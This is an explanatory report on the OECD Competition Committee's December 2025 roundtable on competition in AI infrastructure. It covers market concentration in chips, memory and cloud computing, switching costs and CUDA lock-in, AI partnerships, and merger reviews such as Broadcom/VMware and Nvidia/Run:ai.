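# The OECD roundtable on competition in AI infrastructure

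## What was the roundtable, and what did it examine?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly high-income countries. Its Competition Committee brings together competition experts from member and partner countries. On 4 December 2025 the Committee held a roundtable on the physical inputs to artificial intelligence: chips, the factories that make them, data centres, cloud computing, networks and energy. AI developers cannot work without these inputs, some of which are supplied by only a few companies. Delegates discussed whether those suppliers could use their position to shut out rivals, and what competition authorities could do about it.

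### The Committee and its papers

The Committee has no power over companies and cannot instruct the authorities whose officials attend. The strongest instrument in its field is a Recommendation, which the OECD Council adopts and which commits governments politically but not legally. One example is the 2012 Recommendation on bid rigging in public procurement. A roundtable is less formal and produces no binding ruling, and the Committee holds several a year. The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, write a background note, and authorities can send written contributions. At the session, experts give presentations and delegates describe their own cases and studies. The Secretariat publishes a summary some months later.

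Readers can consult the papers from the December 2025 session, but they know what delegates said mainly through the Secretariat's paraphrase. Competition Policy International (2021) described a similar arrangement at an earlier roundtable, which was closed-door and off the record but had public submissions. The Committee did not settle on a common position in 2025, and according to a footnote in the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026), the text does not necessarily represent the Committee's consensus view. The summary does report agreement on one modest point, that authorities may need to consider how whole ecosystems of products develop as well as the traditional theories about suppliers and their customers.

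The longest document is the background note, *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, by Greg Jackson and Connor Hogg of the OECD's Competition Division. It describes the supply chain, then the features its markets share, then the tools available to authorities. The note is dated 6 November 2025, and the OECD published it on 14 November as No. 330 in its Roundtables on Competition Policy Papers series. It does not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its member governments.

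France, Japan, Israel, Korea, Portugal, the European Union and BIAC sent written contributions. BIAC, also known as Business at OECD, is the body through which national business federations put their views to the organisation. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a collection that shares its title with the background note, summarises all seven contributions. Israel wrote about AI in banking and insurance, and acknowledged that the report its contribution was based on does not focus on infrastructure. The session took place on 4 December, but the covers of these papers give the date as 5 December because the Committee's meeting ran over two days.

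Benoît Cœuré, president of the French competition authority, chaired it. Three experts spoke alongside the Secretariat:

- Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a semiconductor specialist in the OECD's science and technology directorate
- Helena Perrone, an economist at Toulouse Business School
- Marc Bourreau, an economist at Télécom Paris

The first half of the roundtable dealt with mergers and the second with other topics, from antitrust cases to subsidies. The United States and Chinese Taipei also spoke, although neither appears among the written contributions. The OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Competition in AI infrastructure* (2026) and the executive summary are both dated 18 May 2026, more than five months after the event.

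### What the session covered and left out

The Secretariat defined AI infrastructure as the physical infrastructure that generative AI requires. This includes cloud providers and data centres, the energy and networks that serve them, the chips inside them, and the supply chain for those chips. Jackson and Hogg leave out data, model development, finance and skills. They discuss chips at length, and power, cooling, networking and storage more briefly.

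Some of the material falls outside these limits. Jackson and Hogg discuss companies that hire a start-up's key staff instead of buying the start-up, which is a question about skills, and Israel's recommendations concerned access to financial data. Still, the limits explain why the papers contain little about who builds the best chatbot, a subject covered in other OECD work.

The Committee had already discussed other parts of the AI supply chain. In June 2024 it discussed AI and data. The OECD's paper for that discussion, *Artificial intelligence, data and competition*, concluded that it was too early to say how competition in generative AI would develop, but listed access to computing power among the possible barriers. The Committee discussed cloud computing in June 2025. The OECD's Global Forum on Competition then discussed the other end of the chain on 1 and 2 December 2025, two days before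 the infrastructure session. Its background paper, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), covers industries that use AI as an input to the other products they sell.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of 24 June 2026, covers some of what the roundtable left out. It examines the whole chain, from hardware to applications, and measures the market for AI models. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers offering the best available quality for a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically kept that position for only a few months.

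By these measures, the layer that the roundtable excluded looks fairly competitive. But the index tracks only the price per token, the small unit of text by which providers charge, and the OECD points out this limit. AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so a customer's bill can rise while the index falls. The OECD is more pessimistic about the upstream layers. Its brief lists risks for each one and warns that rising energy costs and supply disruptions may favour the few companies that own their infrastructure. It also raises a newer concern, that developers may give their most capable models only to selected partners, and cites Anthropic's decision to restrict the release of its Mythos models for cybersecurity reasons.

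### One chip, from design to rental

An accelerator is a chip that performs many calculations at once, which suits AI much better than an ordinary processor, which works step by step. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images for video games. Some large technology companies also design custom chips, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), for a narrower range of work. A third kind, which customers can reprogram after manufacture, features less in the discussion.

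Sources differ on how specialised custom chips are. Jackson and Hogg describe a custom chip as built for a single function and typically hard-wired to suit a specific algorithm. Kleinhans told the session that these accelerators specialise in AI work but do not depend on a single model. Kleinhans's account is more convincing, since Google has begun to sell its latest accelerator to outside customers, who would have little use for a chip that ran only one algorithm. The difference matters because a custom chip competes more closely with a GPU if it can do more kinds of work.

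**Design software.** Work on an accelerator starts with electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out, simulate and check a chip before production. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens are the leading suppliers. Jackson and Hogg at one point name Arm instead of Siemens, which seems to be a slip, because their own table lists Siemens and Arm mainly licenses chip designs.

Designing a chip can take thousands of engineers several years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chip designers license some of the circuitry as ready-made blocks, such as the interface between a GPU's core and its memory. Kleinhans explained that the licensor and the chip designer negotiate the price of each block confidentially. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators for sale, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft design them mainly for their own data centres, usually with help from a specialist such as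 Broadcom or Marvell. Nvidia has committed to a new generation every year, so designs quickly become outdated.

**Lithography and fabrication.** The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Its machines use light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer, a process called lithography. The newest chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Kleinhans named two foundries that can make cutting-edge accelerators at the necessary scale, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea. Jackson and Hogg add that Intel has reportedly started large-scale production of the most advanced chips in the United States. Designers cannot move freely between foundries, because suppliers tailor the design software and many of the licensed blocks to a particular foundry's process.

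**Memory and packaging.** Accelerators that train models in the cloud depend on high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data quickly enough. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. After fabrication, contractors traditionally cut the wafer into separate chips, enclosed each one in a protective package and tested it. TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly do this work themselves for advanced chips.

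**Server.** The accelerator then goes into a server, and the server goes into a rack with others. Training a large model can take thousands of GPUs that exchange data continuously, so the connections between the chips matter as well as the chips. Software matters too. Programmers write models in general frameworks such as PyTorch, which reach the hardware through another layer of software that the chip's manufacturer supplies, such as Nvidia's CUDA.

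**Data centre.** Servers need a building with electricity, cooling and fast links to the outside world. The industry often measures a data centre's size in megawatts, and energy is the largest running cost, according to evidence gathered by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Jackson and Hogg cite an MIT Technology Review estimate that OpenAI used 50 gigawatt-hours to train GPT-4, its 2023 model, about as much as San Francisco uses in three days. Cooling can also use a lot of water. Building a data centre and connecting it to the grid can take years, much longer than the gap between chip generations.

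**Cloud rental.** Most AI developers rent time on accelerators instead of owning them. They often rent from one of the three largest cloud providers, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, known as hyperscalers. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius specialise in renting out computing power for AI. Bourreau said renting is attractive because costs rise and fall with use and the developer has less to lose when the hardware becomes obsolete. These advantages matter more to small developers than to large ones, which may prefer to build their own infrastructure.

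**AI developers** use the chips for training, in which they build a model from data, or for inference, in which the finished model answers users. Training needs very large clusters of specialised chips, while speed and cost matter more for inference. Kleinhans suggested that authorities analyse the two separately, since a supplier may face stronger competition in one than in the other.

### The terms of competition law

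Some companies operate at several stages of this supply chain, which economists call vertical integration. Google, for example, designs accelerators, runs data centres, invests in undersea cables, rents out cloud capacity and trains the Gemini models. Integration can make a company more efficient, and it can bring a new competitor into a market that badly needs one. But it can also give a company a reason to mistreat some customers, because they are now its rivals.

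A chipmaker that opened its own cloud service could deliver chips late to competing clouds, charge them more or refuse to supply them. This is called foreclosure, which means denying rivals access to inputs or customers, or worsening that access, so that they compete less effectively. A large cloud company could also foreclose independent chip designers by buying chips only from its own design team, which would deprive them of a customer they might need to survive.

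A company can do this sort of damage only if its trading partners have no alternative. This is the idea behind market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, for a sustained time. Dominance is the legal term for a high degree of market power. The usual test, according to Jackson and Hogg, is whether a company can act to a substantial degree independently of its competitors, customers and suppliers. Some jurisdictions also use market share as a shortcut, and EU case law presumes dominance when a company's share is above 50%.

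A company's market share depends on which products are counted, so an authority normally has to define the market first, by asking which products customers would accept as substitutes. A company's share of GPUs may be much higher than its share of all accelerators, and its share may be lower still if the total includes the custom chips that cloud companies make for themselves. Jackson and Hogg state that the OECD did not define markets this way for the shares in their note, so those figures indicate where to look but do not establish that any company is dominant.

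Even proven dominance is not an offence, but abusing it is, for example by using a strong position in one product to force rivals out of another. American lawyers call this monopolisation. A company may hold most of a market because it made the better product, and the hope of doing so is a large part of why companies spend billions on research. In some parts of the AI supply chain, companies compete for the market itself, and the winner supplies most of it for years. Banning dominance would weaken the incentive to compete. The OECD takes the same position in its June 2026 brief, writing that whether concentration causes a competition problem needs further analysis, including of how the companies behave.

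Authorities that find a problem have two broad kinds of remedy. A structural remedy makes a company sell a business or other assets, as Korea required when Synopsys bought Ansys, another maker of engineering software. A behavioural remedy is a promise to act in a certain way, such as Broadcom's promise to the European Commission to keep VMware's software working with competitors' hardware. A sale removes the company's incentive to harm the business it has given up, while a promise leaves the incentive in place and requires somebody to keep checking that the company honours it.

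## Where did participants see market power, and what sustains it?

Most participants saw market power in chips and in the factories and machines that make them. Perrone told the session that access to chips and computing power is, for now, the main source of market power in AI, and that companies selling finished applications face more competition. BIAC argued that AI infrastructure in general is competitive, but conceded in its contribution that chip supply is "relatively highly concentrated".

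### How concentrated are the markets?

Jackson and Hogg collected reported market shares for six parts of the supply chain. A single company has more than 80% of the world market in three of them, and the three largest companies together have more than 60% in each of the others.

| Part of the supply chain | Leading suppliers | Reported global share |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography tools | ASML | Above 80% |
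| Advanced AI chip fabrication | TSMC | Above 80% |
| GPUs for AI | Nvidia | Above 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Above 60% together |
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google | Above 60% together |
| Chip design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens | Above 60% together |

Jackson and Hogg give more exact figures for some of these. In 2024 TSMC did over 60% of contract chip manufacturing and about 90% of the work on the most advanced chips. Its management said that year that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology, but this is the company's own claim, and Samsung has been pursuing orders for custom chips. SK Hynix had more than half of the market for high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Nikon and Canon still make lithography machines, but not ones precise enough for AI accelerators, so ASML has no rival for that work.

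Estimates from 2025 put Nvidia's share of GPUs for AI at over 80%. Japan's contribution also gave a figure of about 80%, but took it from a June 2023 paper by the think tank Bruegel, so it does not confirm the newer estimates. In China, where restrictions limit the use of Nvidia's chips, Nvidia had an estimated 54% of accelerators in 2025 and Huawei had 28%.

None of these shares comes from a formal market definition, and the choice of market can change them a lot. Suppose that chipmakers sell 100 GPUs in a year and Nvidia supplies 85 of them, giving it a share of 85%. Cloud companies also make 30 custom chips of equal power for their own data centres. If the market includes those chips, Nvidia's 85 GPUs are about 65% of the total of 130.

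Two 2026 figures for Nvidia's market share differ in a similar way. In August the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), put Nvidia's share of AI accelerators at about 90%. In November Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. Nvidia is very unlikely to have lost a third of its market in under three months, so the first figure probably covers chips on sale and the second probably includes chips that Google, Amazon and others make for themselves.

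Which figure is more useful depends on the customer. Until recently, developers could rent Google's TPUs through its cloud but could not buy them for their own data centres, so TPUs were an alternative to Nvidia's chips only for developers that rented computing power. Now that Google sells TPUs to outsiders, a competition authority would have more reason to count them.

### Why is it hard to enter?

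The most obvious barrier is cost. The tools in a chip factory can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company can avoid this expense by designing chips and paying TSMC to make them, but it still needs a large research budget. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML together spent almost USD 20 billion on research and development in 2024.

Large suppliers can spread such costs over more sales. If a chip costs USD 500 million to design, the design adds USD 5,000 to the cost of each chip when the company sells 100,000, but only USD 500 when it sells a million. A newcomer with an equally good design would therefore have to charge more or accept losses until it grew. Korea pointed out in its contribution that cloud companies also gain from designing their own chips, which shortens their waiting times and lowers their purchasing costs.

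Long construction times make entry riskier, because an entrant has to commit its money long before it knows what demand will be. Chip factories take even longer to build than data centres. An entrant's equipment may also lose value quickly. Portugal noted in its contribution that the AI cloud company CoreWeave had told investors that the launch of Nvidia's Blackwell chips immediately devalued its systems based on the previous generation. But Portugal also cited an estimate that developers keep training leading models on a top chip for about four years after its release. Older chips seem to lose market value faster than they lose usefulness, which hurts companies that own them more than those that rent them.

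Some of the knowledge needed to make chips is secret. Japan observed at the session that chip factories often rely on trade secrets instead of patents. Unlike a patent, which requires the company to describe the invention and eventually expires, a trade secret can last as long as the company keeps it, and competitors have to work out the method for themselves.

Software is a further barrier to competing with Nvidia. The European Commission found that a supplier of data-centre GPUs needs well-developed software to go with them. Jackson and Hogg describe the case as a merger of "Nvidia and OpenAI", but the decision they cite is about Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among GPUs.

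CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, works only with Nvidia's hardware. Because most AI programmers use Nvidia GPUs, they write tools and improvements for CUDA. Those tools make Nvidia GPUs more useful, so more customers buy them, which attracts more programmers. Economists call this an indirect network effect. A competitor with a faster chip could still lose a sale, because the customer would have to give up years of other people's work on CUDA. Portugal compared this effect, which most other parts of the chip industry lack, with the network effects of operating systems and social networks.

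Some of Nvidia's lead in software may reflect good work. Japan reported that developers value Nvidia's programming environment, CUDA, for its ease of use, and that the makers of AI frameworks have optimised them for Nvidia's GPUs. But once customers depend on CUDA, Nvidia could keep them even if a competitor's product became better.

### What does it take to switch?

Kleinhans explained that training on Nvidia's accelerators requires CUDA, while training on AMD's requires AMD's own software, ROCm, and the two are not interchangeable. A developer that switches has to rewrite the code its engineers tuned for the old chips, even if it works in a general framework such as PyTorch, and the engineers may need new skills. If it owns its data centre, it may also have to update firmware and modify the cooling and power systems. Large customers often have multi-year contracts with minimum volumes or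 exclusivity clauses, so they may have to keep paying their old supplier.

A developer that rents its chips may have to change cloud providers to change chips. The Japan Fair Trade Commission found that this happens when only one cloud offers a particular chip, as was long the case with custom chips such as Google's TPUs. The developer must then move its data and rebuild whatever depended on the old cloud's services, as well as adapt its software to the new chip.

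Cloud companies can add to these costs. Many charge a fee for data that leaves their network, so leaving costs more the more data a customer has stored. They also give start-ups credits for free computing. France found particularly generous credits for AI start-ups and warned in its contribution that they could lock companies in. A start-up that builds its product with one provider's tools while the credits last may find it expensive to leave once it has to pay. France also described automated services that train a model for a customer without giving the customer the model, so a customer who leaves has to rebuild it from scratch.

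Opinions differed on how much this matters. Some respondents told the Japanese authority that moving between clouds is easy, and some providers said they compete by helping customers to move. The link between chip and cloud has also loosened since the roundtable. According to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026), Oracle became the first major cloud outside Google to offer TPUs. A developer that has adapted its software to TPUs can now leave Google's cloud without changing chips.

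### Is inference more competitive than training?

Japan's study is the most detailed source on this question. The Japan Fair Trade Commission published a discussion paper in October 2024 and invited comments from 2 October to 22 November. It received 712 comments and interviewed about 50 companies, experts, ministries and foreign authorities. In June 2025 it published the results in a report on generative AI, *生成AIに関する実態調査報告書ver.1.0* (2025). The version number suggests that the commission plans updates.

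The study found more competition in inference than in training. Developers prefer Nvidia's GPUs for training, partly because of the software. For inference, where low electricity use matters more, Japan reported that chips from large technology companies, established chipmakers and start-ups were attracting attention.

Japan gave no market shares for inference, so its account does not show whether the attention has led to sales. Huxiu later cited an estimate from Jon Peddie Research that about 150 companies were developing more than 200 AI chip designs, and described inference as the opening for many start-ups. But in June, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia's dominance was extending from training deeper into inference. Both reports can be true, because a market can attract many entrants while the leader keeps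 winning most of the orders.

Chips other than Nvidia's can also be used for training. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Amazon designed its Trainium chip for training. The barrier is lower for a company that designs both the chip and the model, since it can write its own software and does not need to persuade outside programmers to leave CUDA. An independent chip designer has no in-house customer. Kleinhans's advice to analyse training and inference separately seems sound, but an authority would also have to distinguish companies that supply their own chips from those that must buy them.

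### How competitive is cloud computing?

Participants disagreed more about the cloud than about chips. Bourreau said the cloud market was generally less concentrated than the chip market, with several large providers and a range of regional and specialised ones. Portugal said concentration was high and choice limited. These views differ mostly because Bourreau was comparing the cloud with chips. Three companies hold a little over 60% of the cloud market between them, which is moderate compared with Nvidia's position in chips but still puts most of the market in a few hands.

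National studies found that local cloud providers compete with the three hyperscalers but are weaker. In Korea, Naver Cloud, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud compete by offering local technical support and by meeting Korean security rules, which helps them with public bodies and banks. The hyperscalers have larger networks and get the newest accelerators earlier. Japan's study found active competition for customers who need GPUs, but the hyperscalers kept a high share of GPU rental in the country.

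Korea's competition authority found no clear evidence of illegal conduct in this part of the market, but recommended close monitoring of how Nvidia sells and allocates GPUs. Japan's authority received no reports of specific actions to restrict access to chips, and some respondents thought a chip supplier would gain nothing from restricting access. By April 2026, Japan's authority was more worried about the cloud. *Big Tech generative AI practices emerge as antitrust concerns, Japan study finds* (Sakamaki, 2026) describes a follow-up study that warned that dominant cloud providers' AI offerings and licensing practices could shut out rivals, and cited the authority's investigation of Microsoft.

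### Do shortages help or hurt competitors?

The national contributions differ on whether GPUs were still scarce in 2025. Japan reported that Nvidia's chips used to be hard to obtain but that supply had since increased. France wrote that the difficulties it had found in 2024 persisted. Portugal described scarcity and sustained price increases, but its evidence for the increases was Nvidia's gross margin, which rose from 34% in 2000 to around 75% in the 2025 financial year. A change over 25 years is weak evidence of a recent shortage, and a margin can rise without a price increase if costs fall.

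A shortage can shut companies out because a supplier that cannot serve everyone has to choose which customers to supply. France found that large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft can buy GPUs in bulk and negotiate preferential agreements, so they get chips even when supplies are short. Smaller buyers have to wait. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that a delay in deliveries from Nvidia in 2024 was a key reason one cloud provider lowered its estimate of AI revenue for 2025. A supplier that also runs a cloud service could put its own projects first, and outsiders would struggle to tell this apart from ordinary scarcity.

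The same shortage can help new companies. Customers who cannot get their preferred chip become willing to try another, and a full order book makes it easier for a new company to borrow. Jackson and Hogg note that several smaller data-centre operators received large orders for this reason. These gains could disappear quickly if demand fell, because the new companies would lose customers and financing at the same time.

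Whether AMD and Google can win business from Nvidia depends on which input is scarce. They can if only Nvidia's GPUs are in short supply. If memory is scarce, they face the same shortage as Nvidia, because every accelerator for training in the cloud needs high-bandwidth memory from the same three companies. The advantage then goes to whoever has secured supplies in advance. TSMC's capacity raises a similar difficulty, and Huxiu reported that Nvidia has secured advanced production through its long relationship with TSMC.

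The Secretariat told delegates in December 2025 that there was an acute shortage of some kinds of server memory. If the shortage extended to high-bandwidth memory, it would probably favour established chip designers, because a newcomer without a supply agreement would have to compete for whatever the established firms had not reserved.

### Can challengers take business from Nvidia?

Bourreau called the AI chip market highly concentrated but potentially contestable, meaning other companies could still enter and win customers. Other chipmakers, cloud companies and large AI developers were working on alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and some smaller suppliers were aiming at particular uses or lower energy consumption. But Bourreau noted that Nvidia's share had stayed fairly stable while the market grew rapidly.

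Companies can increase competition by expanding into new layers of the supply chain. An article from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute argues that this can reduce dependence on a dominant supplier, and Perrone made the same point about cloud companies that invest in chip design, a market few others could afford to enter.

BIAC based its more optimistic view on investment. It cited forecasts that the AI infrastructure industry would grow from USD 135.8 billion in 2024 to between USD 394 billion and USD 521 billion in 2030, and that spending on AI data centres would exceed USD 1.4 trillion by 2027. It also pointed to new investors, from private equity funds to Canada's largest telecommunications company, and concluded that the risk of one winner taking everything was relatively low. This is decent evidence of competition to build data centres but weak evidence of competition in chips,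 because a company that fills a new data centre with Nvidia GPUs adds to Nvidia's sales.

Google's decision to sell its chips is stronger evidence. Kleinhans described it in December 2025 as a new development among American hyperscalers, and by late October 2026 it had grown into a substantial business. Parekh reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs and that about USD 400 billion of Anthropic's commitments for computing power were linked to them. Some of these plans and commitments may change, but both companies are among the largest users of AI chips. Huxiu reported that AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue had more than doubled to USD 6.7 billion. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that chips from AMD and other smaller rivals were starting to win over customers even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November.

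Nvidia sold USD 107.6 billion of data-centre products in a single quarter of 2026, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). This was about sixteen times AMD's figure for a slightly earlier quarter. Hyperscalers, which are building their own chips to replace Nvidia's, bought USD 60.1 billion of this, or 56%. The remaining USD 47.5 billion came from smaller clouds and AI developers. Tunguz describes these buyers as having no competing chips, although OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom.

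The 2026 evidence supports Bourreau's description if "contestable" means only that challengers can win large orders. Economists sometimes use the word more strictly, for a market in which the threat of entry keeps prices close to costs. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, some 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's, suggests that its market is not contestable in this stricter sense. Part of the margin pays for research, which gross margins do not deduct, and part may reflect scarcity, but Nvidia would probably charge less if it feared losing its customers to a new entrant.

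Nvidia's challengers are also mostly very large companies. A start-up cannot design its own accelerator to avoid relying on Nvidia, and if it rents TPUs instead, it depends on Google, which also competes with it in AI models. Competition in chips could therefore increase while market power in cloud computing becomes more concentrated.

### Does the power come from inputs or from users?

Perrone said that market power in search engines and social networks came largely from users and their data, while in AI it came from control of scarce inputs. At the end of the session, Bourreau countered that access to certain users, especially start-ups, could still be valuable to companies that rent out computing power, and gave discounted cloud access as an example of how they win and keep such customers.

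Perrone answered that the comparison described the market at one moment, and that users might matter more as switching became harder. The two positions are compatible. During a shortage, a cloud company with plenty of GPUs can offer them cheaply to start-ups, which may stay after the shortage ends because their software and data are already there. If they do, the company could keep its market power, and an authority that had waited for the shortage to end would still have to deal with it.

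## When can mergers and partnerships shut out rivals, and how have authorities responded?

A merger or partnership that links a powerful supplier to one of its customers can give the supplier a reason to shut out that customer's rivals. Such deals can also help companies invest and lower their costs, so authorities have to examine each one separately.

### How can a deal harm competition, and how can it help?

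According to the OECD's summary of the session, Perrone was concerned about refusals, delays and higher prices for rivals, and also about priority access. Even if all AI developers pay the same price, one that gets new accelerators first can train its next model sooner.

A company that sells computing power, AI models and the interfaces programmers use to reach them can bundle all three. Customers may find this convenient, but those who later want to replace one part may have to replace everything.

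A shareholding in a competitor can weaken competition even when it gives no control. Suppose a cloud company owns 20% of a competitor, and a customer who brings USD 100 of profit to either company moves to the competitor. The cloud company loses USD 100 but recovers USD 20 through its shares, so it has less reason to cut prices to keep the customer.

Perrone also warned about information leaks. A cloud company has to give its chip supplier demand forecasts and technical details, which would be valuable to a competing cloud company linked to the same supplier. Independent companies that fear a leak may share less, which makes it harder for the supplier to meet their needs.

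However, a company that works at several stages of the supply chain keeps more of the benefit from its own research. If a better chip also makes its cloud service more attractive, the company has more reason to develop the chip. Integration can also secure supplies and remove a double mark-up, which arises when two companies with market power each add a profit margin to the same product.

In an invented example, a unit of computing power costs USD 20 to provide, and customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. If a chipmaker and a cloud company each choose their most profitable price, the chipmaker charges the cloud company USD 60, and the cloud company charges customers USD 80 and sells 20 units. A merged company would earn the most by lowering the customer price to USD 60 and selling 40 units. Its profit would be USD 1,600, compared with USD 1,200 for the two separate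 companies combined. But the merged company could still raise the price it charges other clouds.

Deals can also reduce dependence on a powerful trading partner. Perrone's examples included Nvidia's partnerships with smaller clouds, which give Nvidia customers besides the hyperscalers. BIAC argued in the summaries of contributions that smaller companies often need partnerships to compete at all. In Perrone's view, whether a deal's benefits outweigh its harms depends partly on how easily customers can switch suppliers or use several at once.

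### What do the AI partnerships involve?

Jackson and Hogg charted some of the agreements that companies announced over about six weeks in September and October 2025. The headline figures combine firm orders with options and intentions. Nvidia said it intended to invest up to USD 100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. AMD agreed to supply GPUs to OpenAI and gave OpenAI an option to acquire 10% of AMD's shares.

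Nvidia agreed to buy any cloud capacity that the AI cloud company CoreWeave could not sell, under an initial order worth USD 6.3 billion. Such a guarantee can help a smaller cloud company borrow and expand, which adds competition to the hyperscalers. But it also gives Nvidia a financial interest in CoreWeave's sales, which may give it a reason to favour CoreWeave over other small cloud companies when chips are scarce.

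The two OpenAI deals create different incentives. If Nvidia owns part of OpenAI, it gains when OpenAI beats other AI developers, many of which also need Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI owns part of AMD, it gains when AMD sells more chips, including to OpenAI's competitors. The AMD deal therefore looks less likely to shut out rivals and may help AMD challenge Nvidia.

Neither deal seems to have tied OpenAI to one supplier, since it plans to buy Google's TPUs and is working with Broadcom on its own chip. This reduces the concern that Nvidia's investment would close off a large customer to other chipmakers. Smaller developers may still have to wait longer for Nvidia's chips.

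The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined an earlier group of partnerships, between cloud providers and generative AI companies. It wanted to know whether they were a way around merger review or gave the partners an unfair advantage. Jackson and Hogg report three concerns from the FTC staff's study of January 2025:

- The partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineering talent.
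- They could make it harder for the AI developers to change cloud providers, because of both contracts and technology.
- They give the cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that others cannot get.

These were areas to watch, and the staff did not conclude that any partnership had broken the law. The concern about information is the hardest to dismiss because the study describes access that cloud providers already have, while the other two concerns are about possible effects. According to the EU's written contribution, the European Commission has seen a similar exchange, in which large companies supply start-ups with computing capacity at cost and receive access to the start-ups' technology and intellectual property in return.

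### When does it pay to shut out a rival?

Authorities reviewing such a merger usually ask whether the merged company could shut out rivals, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether competition would suffer. Economists can partly answer the question about profit with arithmetic.

Suppose a company sells popular server software and buys a hardware maker. It then makes the software work badly with competing hardware. Some customers who use that hardware switch to the merged company's own, and it earns an extra hardware margin, h, on each of them. The others stop using the software, and the company loses its software margin, v, on each. If s is the share of customers who switch hardware, shutting out the rival pays when:

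s × h > (1 − s) × v, or equivalently s > v ÷ (v + h)

The critical switching rate is the value of s at which gains and losses are equal. With hypothetical margins of 90 for software and 10 for hardware, this rate is 90%. If 95 out of 100 customers switch, the company gains 950 and loses 450. If 85 switch, it gains 850 and loses 1,350. A company with a very profitable product therefore risks a lot when it uses that product to sell a less profitable one.

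This simple version leaves out customers who keep the software despite the poor fit, from whom the company neither gains nor loses. It also covers only one period. Jackson and Hogg point out that foreclosure can be worth a short-term loss if it weakens competitors for years. A company that expected to raise its hardware prices later might go ahead even if fewer than 90% of customers switched.

### Why did the Commission treat VMware and Run:ai differently?

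Broadcom makes chips and other server components, and VMware is the leading supplier of virtualisation software, which lets several separate systems share one server. When Broadcom bought VMware in 2023, the European Commission was mainly concerned about Fibre Channel host bus adapters, cards that connect servers to storage networks. Broadcom had only one competitor in these cards.

A card communicates with VMware's software through a program called a driver, which the card's manufacturer writes and VMware certifies. Charles River Associates' *Broadcom/VMware* (2025), whose authors advised VMware on the merger, explains that customers can run uncertified drivers but usually don't because of the security and compatibility risks. The Commission thought openly refusing to certify drivers would damage VMware's reputation for neutrality. But it found that the merged company could quietly delay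 certification, for example by withholding information, until the rival's card missed the launch of new servers.

VMware earned much more on each server than Broadcom did, so the critical switching rate was very high. The Commission still concluded that foreclosure could be profitable, because server manufacturers choose the cards while their customers choose the virtualisation software. Those customers have invested heavily in the software and in training staff to use it. If the competing card stopped working properly with VMware, manufacturers would probably replace the card, and nearly all customers would keep VMware.

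The OECD papers conflict on how server manufacturers affect the risk of foreclosure. The EU's written contribution says they help reduce it because they have the buying power and skill to combine parts from several suppliers. The session summary gives the manufacturers' role as part of the reason foreclosure could be profitable. Charles River Associates' account of the decision supports the summary's version.

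The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached the opposite conclusion about the merger. It thought customers would trace any serious delay to the merged company, and that a short delay would do little harm because manufacturers often put existing cards in new servers. It therefore tested an outright refusal to certify. From customer questionnaires and the companies' own survey, it found that too few customers would switch. The CMA and the FTC cleared the merger without conditions, while the EU, China and Korea required commitments.

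Charles River Associates object that the Commission treated VMware's high margin as a sign that customers would switch hardware to keep the software. A high margin raises the critical rate, so this reasoning could turn evidence against foreclosure into evidence for it. The objection is fair, but the Commission's argument about who chooses the hardware does not depend on the margin. The decision is weaker on measurement. Charles River Associates report that the Commission relied on qualitative evidence to find that "virtually all" customers would switch, and when the critical rate is so high, a small error in the estimate can reverse the result.

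To address the harm the Commission feared, Broadcom promised competitors long-term interoperability, with access to VMware's programming interfaces, tools and technical support at the same time as its own hardware teams. It also agreed to license its drivers' source code openly and to separate the staff who certify drivers from those who work on hardware.

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which the Commission cleared without conditions in December 2024, raised a similar problem. The Commission found that Nvidia "likely holds a dominant position" in data-centre GPUs, according to the announcement carried by EU Reporter. It considered whether Nvidia could push customers towards Run:ai by making its GPUs work badly with competing software. It also considered whether Nvidia could then make Run:ai's software work badly with competing GPUs, which would make those GPUs harder to sell.

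The Commission found that Nvidia had neither the ability nor the incentive to do this. Many of the tools that link GPUs to this kind of software are open source, so competitors could keep using them. Nvidia also could not see which companies relied on which tools, so it could not target them. The market for Run:ai's type of software was tiny compared with Nvidia's GPU sales, so the plan would be profitable only if it strengthened Nvidia's position in GPUs. According to DatacenterDynamics' *European Commission approves Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai*, the Commission also noted that Run:ai had no significant market position and that customers had enough alternatives.

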